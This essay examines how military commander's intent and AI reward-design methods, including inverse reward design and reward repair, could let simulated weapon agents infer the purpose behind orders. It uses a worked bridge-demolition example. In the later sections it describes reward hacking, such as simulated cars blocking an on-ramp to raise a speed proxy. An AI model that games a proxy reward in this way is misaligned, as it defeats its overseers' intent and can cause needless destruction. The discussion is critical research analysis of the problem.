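# Inferring the purpose behind military orders as a training signal for weapon agents

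## What is a commander's intent, and how much of it does an order carry?

A commander's intent is the short statement in a military order of why an operation is taking place and what situation the commander wants when it ends. Most of the rest of the order lists tasks. The commander chooses each task for a purpose, but a task can stop serving its purpose when circumstances change. For example, a company may be ordered to destroy a bridge so that an enemy column cannot cross it. If the column turns back on its own, the company is still under orders to destroy the bridge even though the reason for doing so is gone. Officers have argued for more than a century about how much of the reason for an order to pass down.

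Engineers now meet the same gap when they build weapon agents, which are learned systems that control or task armed platforms. Researchers mostly study these agents in simulation. The agent learns from a numerical score that somebody has to write before training begins, and the score tends to measure the task because the task is easy to check. Several methods treat an order, or a hand-written score, as evidence about the purpose behind it. Inverse reward design works from the score, other methods infer goals from language, and others learn from a commander's feedback. These methods might make it possible to reward a weapon agent for reaching the intended end state, and such an agent might then accept an order to stop, but both depend first on how much of the purpose an order carries.

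### Task, purpose and end state

The main US text on commander's intent is the Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019). It takes its definition from JP 3-0, the joint manual for all the services, which defines intent as a "clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" and of the military end state the commander wants. Commanders state their intent so that subordinates can still achieve that end state when the plan has failed and nobody is sending new orders.

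The 2019 edition of ADP 6-0 seems to be current. USAREUR-AF's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), an unofficial draft from the Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa, dates both ADP 6-0 and its companion on the operations process, ADP 5-0, to 31 July 2019. The newer material is in the lower-level field manuals FM 5-0 and FM 6-0, which contain tactics and procedures for commanders and staffs. The U.S. Army announced these manuals in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*.

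A task is the action an order names, and the purpose is the reason for carrying it out. The end state is the set of conditions the commander wants in place when the operation ends. The U.S. Army suggests describing it by how the friendly force should stand in relation to the enemy, the terrain and civil considerations. In the bridge case, the task is to destroy the bridge and the purpose might be to keep the column from crossing before dawn. The end state might be that at sunrise the column is on the far bank, the friendly force is in position on the near bank, and the local population can still cross the river. Only the last of these conditions gives a reason to spare the bridge, and an order that states only the task omits it.

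An intent statement may also list "key tasks", the activities that the force as a whole must perform to reach the end state. These fit a little awkwardly in a statement about ends, and the Army asks commanders to give the purpose of each one. Every commander's intent also has to fit within the intent of the commander two levels up, so keeping the column off the near bank serves a purpose of the brigade's, which serves a purpose of the division's. Anyone who proposes to infer "the purpose" of an order therefore has to choose which level of command to infer it for.

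In the Army's view, an intent statement longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, and soldiers two echelons down should be able to remember it without the order in front of them. So even a perfect statement deliberately leaves out some of what the commander has in mind.

Armies tell subordinates the purpose of an order because the people who wrote the plan won't be there when it fails. The U.S. Army reasons that no plan covers every possibility, no single person can make every decision in a battle, and the junior leader on the scene often sees more than headquarters does. The Prussians reached this conclusion after Napoleon defeated them at Jena, and the German army codified it in its 1888 drill regulation under the name Auftragstaktik, roughly "mission-type tactics". Patterson's 1995 monograph, *Commander's Intent*, traces the American version to Eben Swift, who taught at Fort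 Leavenworth in the 1890s, and to the Field Service Regulations of 1905, whose order format included a paragraph headed "Intentions of the Commanding Officer". However, Patterson found that German commanders shared their intentions according to need and security, partly because a subordinate who knew too much of the plan might execute a change to it badly. Swift wrote in 1906 that, below the commander, only the staff needed to know his future intentions.

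Subordinates follow the plan until they realise that it no longer suits the situation. If they know the commander's intent, they then have a duty to act toward it on their own responsibility and report when they can. The U.S. Army calls this disciplined initiative. Subordinates should call first if there is time, but if they are unsure whether to call or to seize a passing opportunity, the Army tells them to act, provided the action stays within the intent. This is a sensible default for officers whose judgment their commander has had time to learn, and the Army makes competence and mutual trust conditions of this approach. It is much more doubtful for a weapon agent, which would act on a wrong idea of the purpose as readily as on the right one.

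### Rewards, and the bridge

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to train an agent, the program that chooses actions, in simulation. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation and picks an action, and the simulator returns a new situation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps situations to actions, usually a neural network with many adjustable weights. Training runs the simulation repeatedly and changes the weights so that actions that led to more total reward become more likely. Unless the developers feed the text of the order into the network, the agent learns what counts as success only from the reward.

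Developers train the policy on one set of scenarios and test it on new ones. A policy can fail the test because it lacks skill, or because the reward measured the wrong thing and the training scenarios never exposed the error. The reward function a person writes is a proxy reward, and it may miss part of the intended objective, which is what that person wanted. The agent never observes the intended objective directly.

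In a worked example with invented numbers, the commander gives the order "destroy the bridge" for one of two purposes. Purpose D is to keep an enemy column from crossing before dawn. It is worth 1 if the column does not cross, less 0.4 if the force destroys the bridge needlessly. Purpose B is to have the bridge down whatever this column does, perhaps because the commander expects others later in the week. It is worth 1 if the bridge is down and 0 if it stands. Before any evidence, each purpose has a probability of 0.5. Another assumption is that a column that is still coming will cross if the bridge is standing.

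| Situation | Action | Worth under D | Worth under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column still coming | Destroy the bridge | 1 | 1 |
| Column still coming | Leave it | 0 | 0 |
| Column has turned back | Destroy the bridge | 0.6 | 1 |
| Column has turned back | Leave it | 1 | 0 |

The two purposes give identical scores while the column is still coming, so training can't separate them if every scenario has a column on the road. A designer who uses the obvious proxy, one point for a destroyed bridge, will see excellent results but has chosen purpose B, probably without noticing. This becomes visible only if a test scenario has the column turn back and the agent destroys the bridge anyway.

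The alternative is to keep both purposes open and weigh them by the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. For some piece of evidence e,

P(D | e) = P(e | D) × P(D) / [ P(e | D) × P(D) + P(e | B) × P(B) ]

P(D) is the prior, the probability of purpose D before seeing the evidence, here 0.5. P(e | D) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing evidence e if the commander's purpose is D. The result, P(D | e), is the posterior. In practice, the likelihoods come from an observation model, which is an assumption about how likely a person is to give a certain order, reward or verdict for each objective they might have. Most of the difficulty in this field lies in that assumption.

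Suppose the commander gives the order and later asks over the radio where the column is. If a commander with purpose D would ask this 80 percent of the time and one with purpose B 20 percent of the time, the posterior for D is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Once the column has turned back, the agent can decide whether to destroy the bridge by comparing the average value of each choice. If p is the probability of D, destroying the bridge is worth 0.6p + (1 − p), or 1 − 0.4p, and leaving it is worth p. The two are equal at p = 1/1.4, about 0.71. At the prior of 0.5, destroying is better by 0.8 to 0.5, and after the radio question, leaving is better by 0.8 to 0.68. The threshold is well above one half because needless destruction loses only 0.4 under D, while leaving the bridge standing loses the full point under B. If needless destruction also lost a full point, the threshold would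 fall to 0.5. The agent therefore needs to know how much each outcome is worth as well as how probable it is, and an order seldom supplies either.

The same formula applies to the order itself. If a commander with either purpose would certainly say "destroy the bridge" while a column is approaching, both likelihoods are 1 and the posterior stays at 0.5, so the order carries no information about which purpose the commander has. An agent that starts at even odds will spare the bridge only if the evidence is more than 2.5 times as likely under D as under B. Commanders write an intent paragraph to try to supply evidence that strong, and there is some research on how often this works between people.

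### How well officers recover the intent

*Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, reviews several of these studies. In one, the psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 intent statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words and often departed from doctrine in content and structure. In another, Winner and colleagues compared statements that prescribed courses of action with statements that gave the commander's priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost. The statements with explicit priorities produced better shared interpretation and more adaptability. This is encouraging for writing a reward, because priorities, unlike a list of actions, are close to what a reward function has to specify.

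Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer and professor at West Point, describes a brigade commander at the National Training Center in California who took pride in his clear, doctrinal intent statements. The one Shattuck examined mostly described method, unit by unit. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify a mission, the brigade commander replied with some frustration that this was his priority, and that if it went wrong another task force would not get through. Shattuck thought this reply was arguably the clearer statement of intent. A reward built from the written statement would score a list of sub-tasks, while one built from the reply could score whether the other task force got through, which is much closer to an end state.

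Shattuck also ran the study that bears most directly on the question. Four active-duty battalions took part: two armor, one mechanized infantry and one ground cavalry squadron. The battalion commanders and their operations officers knew the study was about intent. The company commanders, four in each battalion, were told only that it was a garrison exercise in writing orders.

Each battalion commander received a brigade order, based on a real training-center scenario, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to turn it into a battalion order with an intent statement. The company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to him. The planning time and the briefings made this a fairly generous test.

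An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, something had blocked the companies from completing their specific mission, but they could still achieve the battalion commander's higher objectives. In the second, the companies had completed their missions without much trouble and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck judged that the intent statements contained enough information to guide a response to either report. The battalion commander said how he expected each company commander to respond. The company commanders then saw the same reports and gave their responses, which the battalion commander judged against his own.

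Four company commanders in each of four battalions responded to two reports, giving 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that the company commander's decision matched their intent in 17 of them, or 53 percent. Shattuck examined those 17 more closely and found that in three, the company commander had misread the information and reached the right decision by coincidence. In three more, the battalion commander had accepted a decision that differed substantially from his own because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding those six leaves 11 of 32, or 34 percent.

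The data show no visible link between the results and how long company commanders had worked for their battalion commander, which ranged from a week to 21 months. The successful company commanders began by establishing where the friendly and enemy forces were, referred explicitly to the intent statement and to procedures in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. The unsuccessful ones generally did not refer to the intent statement. Some misjudged the information they had or proposed a move for which there was no time, some would not decide without more information, and some kept to the assigned mission even when an event in a neighbouring area put the larger objective at risk. In a few cases, company and battalion commanders disagreed about what a doctrinal term such as "delay" meant.

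The sample is small, so a standard 95 percent interval around 11 in 32 runs from about 20 to 52 percent, and the real uncertainty is wider because each officer answered twice. The answers were open-ended, so there is no chance baseline to compare with. The finding that familiarity made no difference is weaker still, since there were only sixteen officers. Even so, a result this low would be very unlikely if intent statements worked reliably.

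Much of the failure came from how officers read the intent statement, and the most common fault Shattuck saw was forgetting to look at it. An agent that takes the statement as an input on every decision avoids that fault, but this doesn't resolve the ambiguity of a word like "delay". Two officers with the same schooling attached different meanings to it, and an agent that learned the word from a third source would attach its own.

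*The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (War on the Rocks, 2025) urges the Army to capture data about how its leaders make decisions and use it to refine its algorithms. If that data resembled Shattuck's, an agent that imitated the subordinates would be copying people who missed their commander's intent about two times in three. An agent that learned from the commanders' approvals would do better, but 6 of the 17 approvals went to answers that were lucky or substantially different, and the approvals alone do not show which ones. The agent would therefore get full reward for a right answer that it reached by misreading the map.

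Shattuck's design would also work almost unchanged as a test for weapon agents. It holds the order fixed, changes the situation so that the task and the purpose require different actions, and records what the commander would want before anyone else answers. It lacks the case in the bridge example, where events have already achieved the purpose but the task is still undone.

### What a robot would have to interpret

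Holder drew on the human studies to set out what "intent" could mean when a soldier gives a robot a spoken order. His working definition covers what the human wants the robot to do and, in certain circumstances, the robot's ability to infer the human's objective or purpose and choose behaviour that fits. He then described seven types of intent behaviour, roughly in order of how much interpretation they need.

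| Type | What the robot has to work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic commands | Little beyond its own route | Go to a waypoint and watch |
| 2. Ambiguous references | Which object or place the speaker means | Go behind the parked car |
| 3. Performance conditions | What an abstract condition requires in practice | Go there undetected |
| 4. Determine tasking | Which actions a broader assignment calls for | Check the route before the unit departs |
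| 5. Adaptation from the goal | That the situation has changed, and what now takes priority | Break off to help a casualty |
| 6. Several humans | Whose input counts, and whose comes first | Conflicting requests from one team |
| 7. No consistent human input | Its own tasks, from an end state or mission-level role | Long unattended duty |

Holder says a real test of intent needs ambiguity and room to act beyond the information given, which he finds only from type 4 upward. In the first three types, the robot is told its task and has some freedom only in how to carry it out. The bridge example, where the column has gone, is a type 5 problem. The abilities he lists for that type include noticing signs that the commander's plan has failed or was flawed, and passing on information that could change or cancel it. He notes that the robot must know the planned mission and its end state to do this,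 and an agent that gets one point for destroying a bridge doesn't know them.

Holder borrows a distinction between explicit intent, which a commander puts into orders and procedures, and implicit intent, the expectations and values that people absorb over years of shared experience. Teams with less implicit intent need more explicit intent. A robot has very little implicit intent, so people have to spell more out for it, and Holder warns that this extra work could cancel the benefit of having the robot. He did not expect robots to use much implicit knowledge in the near term, and thought that whatever they needed would have to be coded as rules. He was writing before large language models, and that expectation has held up poorly now that the Pentagon has set up a contest for tasking drones in plain language. His question about how much an agent could learn from reading doctrine and written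 accounts of military experience, rather than living through it, is still relevant.

The framework is limited for weapon agents in particular because Holder assumed that autonomous agents would have no authority to use lethal force. He said that if this changed, they would need a much wider set of rules and far more reasoning about intent. He also allowed for a robot to ask when an order is unclear, but said it must first recognise the need to ask. In the bridge example, an agent with the proxy reward would have no reason to call because, unlike an agent that holds D and B at even odds, it has no doubt to report.

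Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute, proposes giving drones a version of commander's intent to fall back on when jamming cuts them off from their operators. He would load the key tasks and the end state before launch. He considers key tasks the most important component for this purpose because discrete, well-defined tasks are the easiest to translate into machine inputs. The scheme looks reasonable for his example, a reconnaissance flight in which the drone comes back into contact to hand over what it found. But key tasks are the part of an intent statement that most resembles an ordinary order. If the preloaded list contained "destroy the bridge" and the column turned back after launch, the commander would want to call off the drone but couldn't reach it. The drone could then recognize that the task no longer served its purpose only if it carried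 a usable version of the end state.

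## How can a hand-written reward be read as evidence of what its designer wanted?

Inverse reward design is a method for inferring a designer's purpose from the proxy reward they wrote. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind and check that it produces good behaviour in those. The reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, but weak evidence of what they want in others.

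In one example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so her reward covers only those. When the robot comes to a field of lava, the reward for driving across is whatever number her terrain detector produces, and the robot may well drive in. A robot that knew she had never tested it near lava could infer that her reward was not evidence of what she wanted it to do there.

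### From the reward back to the objective

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start with the designer's task, which they call the reward design problem, a term from Satinder Singh and colleagues. The problem has four parts, which are the intended objective, a training world, the set of reward functions the designer could write, and a model of how the agent would behave in the training world under each of them. The designer looks for a reward that makes the agent behave well as measured by the intended objective. In the inverse problem, the agent doesn't know the intended objective, but it knows the other three parts and which reward the designer chose.

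One assumption connects the two problems. A designer is more likely to write a particular proxy reward the better the resulting behaviour in training serves the intended objective. As an observation model, this becomes

P(proxy | objective) = exp(β × V) / Z(objective)

V is the average score, under the objective, of the agent's behavior in training when it pursues the proxy. In the original paper, every reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable quantities such as the number of grass cells crossed. V is then the sum of the agent's average feature counts, each multiplied by the objective's weight for that feature.

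β is the rationality parameter. At zero the designer picks a reward at random, and as β grows the designer becomes ever more certain to pick the best one. With β at 5, if one proxy leads to training results worth 0.2 more than another's, the designer is about 2.7 times as likely to write it. For a difference of 0.5 the factor is about 12.

Z is the normalising constant, the sum of exp(β × V) over every reward the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

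P(objective | proxy) ∝ P(objective) × exp(β × V) / Z(objective)

Leaving Z out would give wrong answers. Suppose we added one point to every outcome's score under purpose D in the bridge example. The commander would want the same things, but with β at 5 the top of the fraction would grow about 148-fold, and without Z, D would look far more probable. Z grows by the same factor, so dividing by it cancels the change.

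Z also makes the method computationally demanding. It is a sum with one term for every possible reward function, and computing each term requires solving a planning problem to find what an agent would do under that reward. With ten features and ten possible weights for each, there are ten billion reward functions. If the weights can take any value, the sum becomes an integral that nobody can evaluate directly. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable.

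Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In the sampling approximation, they drew a limited number of reward functions, worked out the behaviour under each, and added up only those terms. They found that including the candidate objective in the sum helped.

The demonstration approximation compares the agent's behaviour with other possible behaviour, instead of comparing the proxy with other possible rewards. The agent works out what it would do in training under the proxy, and treats this behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times. It then applies inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique for inferring a reward from demonstrations. The agent uses a larger β when it assumes the designer is better at writing rewards.

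### The bridge example worked through

Suppose the designer of the bridge simulation can write only two proxies. "Bridge down" gives one point if the bridge is down, and "no crossing" gives one point if the column fails to cross. Once the column has turned back, "no crossing" gives its point whether or not the agent destroys the bridge, so we also have to assume that an agent leaves the bridge alone when destroying it would earn nothing extra.

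If the column comes in every training scenario, the agent destroys the bridge every time under either proxy, and doing so is worth 1 under both purpose D (stop this column) and purpose B (have the bridge down regardless). A designer with either purpose is therefore equally likely to write either proxy, so every likelihood is 0.5 and the posterior stays at 0.5. The agent learns nothing about the purpose from the choice of proxy, even if the designer chose it carefully.

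Now let the column turn back in half of the training scenarios.

| Proxy | What the agent does | Average worth under D | Average worth under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bridge down" | Always destroys the bridge | 0.8 | 1 |
| "No crossing" | Destroys it only if the column is coming | 1 | 0.5 |

With β at 5, a designer with purpose D writes "bridge down" with probability exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(5)), or 0.269. A designer with purpose B writes it with probability exp(5) / (exp(5) + exp(2.5)), or 0.924. With even prior odds, the posterior for B is 0.924 / (0.924 + 0.269) = 0.775. The proxy is the same as before, and only the training scenarios have changed. Applying the demonstration approximation to each scenario separately gives a posterior of 0.82 for the same case, and also leaves it at 0.5 when the column always comes.

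What the reward reveals therefore depends on the range of scenarios the designer had in mind. The following posteriors all use β = 5.

| Share of training scenarios where the column turns back | P(B) after "bridge down" | P(D) after "no crossing" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One in ten | 0.580 | 0.593 |
| Half | 0.775 | 0.906 |
| All | 0.893 | 0.992 |

The one-in-ten row shows a weakness in the method. If the designer had purpose D and correctly wrote "no crossing", the posterior for D is still only 0.593. That is below the 0.71 at which sparing the bridge becomes the better choice, so the agent destroys it even when the column has turned back. An agent that took the same reward literally would have left it standing. Treating a reward as evidence protects against careless designers, but it can lead to worse decisions when the designer was careful. Lowering β has the same effect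 as reducing the share of scenarios in which the column turns back, because only the product of the two matters in this example. A share of one half with β at 1 gives the same figures as a share of one in ten with β at 5.

The agent also needs an accurate record of the scenarios the designer watched before settling on the reward, because the whole inference depends on it. If the developers' files show the column turning back half the time, but the designer only watched runs in which it came, the agent will compute 0.775 when the right answer is 0.5. In a simulation, it is easy to log which runs the designer watched.

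### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of target, grass, dirt and lava cells on which a robot moves in four directions. The intended objective was to reach the target quickly while staying off the grass and out of the lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. The four conditions differed in what the robot could perceive.

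| Condition | What the robot perceives | What goes wrong if it takes the proxy literally |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | One indicator for each terrain type, including lava | Training never tested the weight on lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with indicators for grass, dirt and target | The sensors agree in training, but lava looks like target to one and grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 noisy numbers per cell, with a distribution that depends on the terrain | A linear reward fitted to safe terrain gives lava an arbitrary value |
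| Classifier features | The output of a classifier that knows only grass, dirt and target | The classifier may label lava as target |

In the first two conditions, the researchers drew the proxy reward at random. In the other two, they started from a reward of +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. For raw observations, they fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of the three safe terrains, and for classifier features, they applied the three reward values to the classifier's output.

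Inverse Reward Design reports the share of test runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. One robot treated the proxy reward as the true objective. The others used one of the two approximations to compute a posterior over objectives, then planned cautiously for the worst objective that was still plausible. With terrain indicators, the robots that used inverse reward design reliably avoided the lava and were less often drawn to cells that looked like the target to only one sensor. They did about as well with raw observations, which is more impressive because they had no indicator for lava.

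Every method did much worse with classifier features. The robot classified each cell before scoring it, so there was a fair chance that at least one lava cell on a map would be misclassified as a target. The inference also got worse because it planned over terrain labelled by the classifier. It had to find a linear reward that explained the behaviour, and estimate the uncertainty in that reward, after a non-linear step had distorted the observations. This is discouraging for weapon agents, whose inputs are likely to be classifier labels such as "vehicle" or "bridge".

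Scoring a robot on whether it enters lava favours caution, since a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they note that a cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as unfamiliar lava. Lavaland therefore shows that a robot can use the posterior to identify which parts of its reward to distrust, but not that it learns what the designer wanted in those parts.

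In a military simulation, the equivalent of lava is any part of the end state that never came up in training, such as the local population's access across the river. If no training scenario contained civilians who needed the bridge, every weight on their access fits the designer's reward equally well. The agent could then treat the importance of their access as unknown, which is a good reason to ask.

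Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name several limits. They used only linear rewards, and the method can't be expected to work if the true objective isn't among those the agent considers. Each inference requires solving a planning problem, so the method is slow in large environments. Their error model also treats a designer's mistakes as independent, whereas real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. A team that always thinks about columns arriving will leave the same gap in every reward it writes, a pattern that no formula with a single β describes well.

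### Asking for more than one reward

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to choose follow-up questions for a reward's designer. In its example, a shopper adjusts the reward of a flight-booking assistant until it picks her favourite, a nonstop daytime flight for $7. From this the assistant learns only which flight she liked best, not whether she would prefer a $6 overnight flight to an $8 daytime one. So the method shows her two reward functions, one that would buy the overnight flight and one that would buy the daytime flight, and asks which is better. It chooses each question to give the largest expected drop in its uncertainty about what she wants.

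The tests used simulated designers who answered according to the likelihood formula. In one test, the agent chose among 100 flights with 20 features each. In the other, called Chilly World, it had to approach or avoid 20 hot and cold objects on a ten-by-ten grid. The tests measured regret, the true reward an agent loses by acting on what it has inferred. After as few as five questions, offering designers small random sets of rewards led to lower regret in new environments than offering the full set repeatedly. Choosing questions for how informative they were lowered regret further.

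The agent assumed the simulated designers' true β, 0.5, which favors the method, and Mindermann and colleagues say it still needs a study with real people. In their most worrying result, the objective's features interacted but the agent assumed they didn't. It became confident about the objective and then performed badly in new environments. Purpose D has such an interaction, because destroying the bridge carries a penalty of 0.4 only when the column isn't coming. An agent with one weight for "bridge down" and another for "column coming" could not represent this, and extra questions might only make the agent surer of the wrong answer.

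Such questions also can't separate the two purposes if the column comes in every training scenario, since designers with either purpose would give the same answers. Mindermann and colleagues list as a limitation that the method cannot infer the weight of a feature that is absent from training. To separate the purposes, the designer has to consider a different scenario.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, have the designer write a separate reward for each scenario, which is easier than finding one that works in all of them. The agent combines the separate rewards by multiplying their likelihoods:

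P(objective | all proxies) ∝ P(objective) × P(proxy 1 | objective, scenario 1) × … × P(proxy N | objective, scenario N)

This treats each reward as an independent choice, given the objective. In the bridge example, a reward written for a scenario with the column on the road is uninformative, as before, but one written for a scenario where the column has turned back is very informative. If the designer writes "bridge down" there, that choice has a likelihood of 0.119 under D and 0.993 under B, and the posterior for B rises to 0.893. If the designer writes "no crossing", the posterior for D rises to 0.992.

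Ratner and colleagues tested this on people, and their study is the best evidence in this line of work that a person can supply usable rewards. They recruited 30 people online for a grid-world task and 60 for a task with a simulated robot arm that had to move around a vase and a person. Participants used sliders to set the reward's weights, either for all the training scenarios at once or for one at a time. On average, working on one scenario at a time took 51.4 percent less time and scored 84.6 percent higher for ease of use. The resulting rewards also led to 69.8 percent less regret in new scenarios.

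Part of that advantage could have come from the Bayesian inference, so the researchers also applied inference to the single reward people wrote for all the scenarios. The single reward then did better, but still not as well as the separate rewards. In follow-up studies, separate rewards helped most when each scenario contained three or four of the five terrain types, and little when it contained two or all five. The time saved was significant with five scenarios but not with three, seven or nine.

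The researchers showed participants the desired path and asked for a reward that would produce it, so the participants did not have to decide what they wanted. A commander or simulation designer has no such path to copy. The studies therefore show that people can express a known preference more easily in pieces, but not whether people know their preference in the first place.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the agent chooses the scenarios for which the designer writes rewards. The designer writes a reward for the scenarios so far, and the agent updates its posterior, then searches a large set of candidate scenarios for the one where the designer's next reward would be most informative. In the bridge example at even odds, a scenario with the column on the road has an expected information gain of zero, while one where the column has turned back has an expected gain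 of about 0.70 bits, out of the one bit needed to settle the question. Shattuck had to invent such situations by hand for his company commanders, but this method would find them automatically, provided the simulator can produce them.

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and obstacles. With simulated designers, it led to lower regret than choosing scenarios at random or the most crowded ones. They then ran a study in which 14 robotics experts from their institution revised their rewards over four rounds. The study had no true reward for comparison, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding or leaving the road. The rewards revised using the agent's scenarios led to the fewest violations.

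Some of the most useful scenarios broke none of the seven rules. In a few, the car narrowly missed another vehicle, and the experts rated these highly as edge cases. A search for rule violations alone would not have found them. It would probably also miss a needless demolition of the bridge, which breaks no obvious rule and looks like a completed mission.

The method takes a lot of computation. Each round requires solving a planning problem for every sampled objective in every candidate scenario, so 1,000 objectives and 100 scenarios would mean 100,000 planning problems. The driving model was simple enough to solve many at once, but according to He and Dragan, simply running reinforcement learning, the usual training method, inside this loop is intractable. The method also works best when the candidate scenarios cover everything that could happen after deployment, and there is no guarantee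 that a wargame's scenarios will.

### When the designer is wrong about the world

A designer may also misunderstand how the simulation works. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but has mixed up the switches, so any reward that looks right to the supervisor makes the agent press the wrong one. The paper uses this example to prove that there may be no single true reward for both the world as the supervisor understands it and the real one, and presents the result as an objection to inverse reward design.

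The objection is sound for rewards attached to actions, but the example seems to depend on rewarding actions. If the supervisor could reward reaching the safe state, whichever switch led there, the same reward would be right in both worlds. This is a fairly strong argument for rewarding end states where possible, since such a reward can still be right when its designer is mistaken about how to reach them.

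A designer's mistaken beliefs can still mislead the inference. Suppose the designer has purpose D and thinks the bridge is the only crossing, while the simulator contains a ford upstream. The designer would then consider "bridge down" a good proxy. An agent that knows about the ford and assumes the designer does too will reason that someone who wanted to stop the column would be less likely to ignore it, and will shift its belief toward B. To avoid this, the agent needs a model of the designer's beliefs as well as their goals. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose inferring the designer's expectations, meaning which states the agent should reach or avoid and how often. The agent can carry these expectations over from the designer's model of the world to its own, and it asks the designer about them when it is unsure.

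*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to things people leave unsaid because they consider them inevitable. A tourist asks for a route to a museum and expects to walk through the city centre, not knowing that there is a metro. The tourist may want to pass through the centre but didn't think to mention it. The proposed agent looks for states that are unavoidable in the user's version of the task but avoidable in its own. If its plan can't include all of them, it asks the user about as few as possible.

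A commander who pictures a ground party going to the bridge might likewise assume that it will pass the command post, where somebody could still stop it, but a drone would fly straight to the bridge. Tulli and colleagues assume that the agent has a set of possible models of the user's beliefs and that the user answers each question correctly. The second assumption is easier to accept, because people can often recognise an omission when somebody points it out, even if they could not have listed it beforehand.

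### Repairing the reward instead

Inverse reward design also assumes that the proxy works reasonably well in training. If it doesn't, the agent can infer the wrong purpose. In one traffic benchmark, a proxy for average speed leads automated cars to block a motorway on-ramp so that no other cars can join. An agent that trusted the designer would take the blocked ramp as evidence that the designer was happy with it.

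Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, drop the assumption and keep the proxy only as a starting point. They add a learned correction to it:

repaired reward = proxy reward + correction

The method first trains an agent on the proxy. A person then compares its runs with runs from a reference policy, such as an older policy or a simple set of heuristics, and picks the better run in each pair. A neural network learns the correction from these choices, the agent trains again, and the cycle repeats. The training objective keeps the correction close to zero where the proxy already ranks the runs correctly. Where the proxy ranks them wrongly, the objective favours lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better one's. In the bridge example, the person would compare a run in which the agent destroys the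 bridge after the column has left with one in which the reference policy spares it. Under purpose D, the correction would then reduce the reward for that demolition and leave other rewards mostly unchanged.

The researchers tested this method on four benchmarks where the proxy is known to fail: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a toy gardening task. After the first round of comparisons, no competing method beat it on any benchmark. The competitors included methods that learned a reward from scratch and methods that corrected the proxy in other ways. On every benchmark except traffic, it significantly outperformed each competitor in at least one round. On the insulin benchmark, however, further training on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse. The preferences came from a formula applied to the true reward, so the results are weak evidence of how the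 method would work with tired or inconsistent people. Each average also covers only three training runs.

This approach handles far larger problems than Lavaland, partly because it doesn't compute a posterior over rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people find it hard to supply prior probabilities over rewards and that learned priors may be brittle. But this leaves the agent with one reward and no measure of its uncertainty about it. If the simulator never turns the column back, the person never sees the relevant pair of runs, and the repaired reward keeps the original mistake.

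*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes weakening the agent's learning updates wherever the proxy reward is likely to be far from the true reward. It defines reward hacking as cases where the proxy reward for an action is much higher than the true reward. In the bridge example under purpose D, the "bridge down" reward is 0.4 too high for a needless demolition and a full point too low for sparing the bridge. The definition doesn't cover the second, larger error. Weaker updates might stop the agent from learning the wrong behaviour too firmly, but the agent would not learn from them which behaviour was right.

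Other recent work starts from an instruction and produces the reward. *RDA* (2026), named after its "reward design agent", restates the reward design problem so that the designer supplies a text or video instruction and the system searches for a reward function that makes a trained agent follow it. A score function measures how well the agent's behaviour matches the instruction. The designer no longer has to write a reward by hand, but the result depends on how the score function represents the instruction, and a literal reading would bring back the "bridge down" proxy.

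## How can the wording of an order be turned into probabilities over purposes?

Pragmatic inference means interpreting an utterance by comparing it with what the speaker could have said instead. A commander who says "destroy the bridge" could have added "in order to stop the column". If commanders who only want to stop the column usually add those words, leaving them out is evidence of another purpose. An agent can therefore learn about the purpose of an order from its wording, even when the task fits both purposes equally well.

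Suppose a commander with purpose D (stop this column) adds the phrase 80 percent of the time. One with purpose B (have the bridge down regardless) adds it 10 percent of the time, perhaps because the column is the most pressing of several reasons. At even prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(D | phrase) = 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.889

P(D | no phrase) = 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.182

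Once the column has turned back, sparing the bridge is the better choice if the probability of D is above 0.71. The phrase raises the agent's probability of D well above that threshold, and its absence lowers it substantially.

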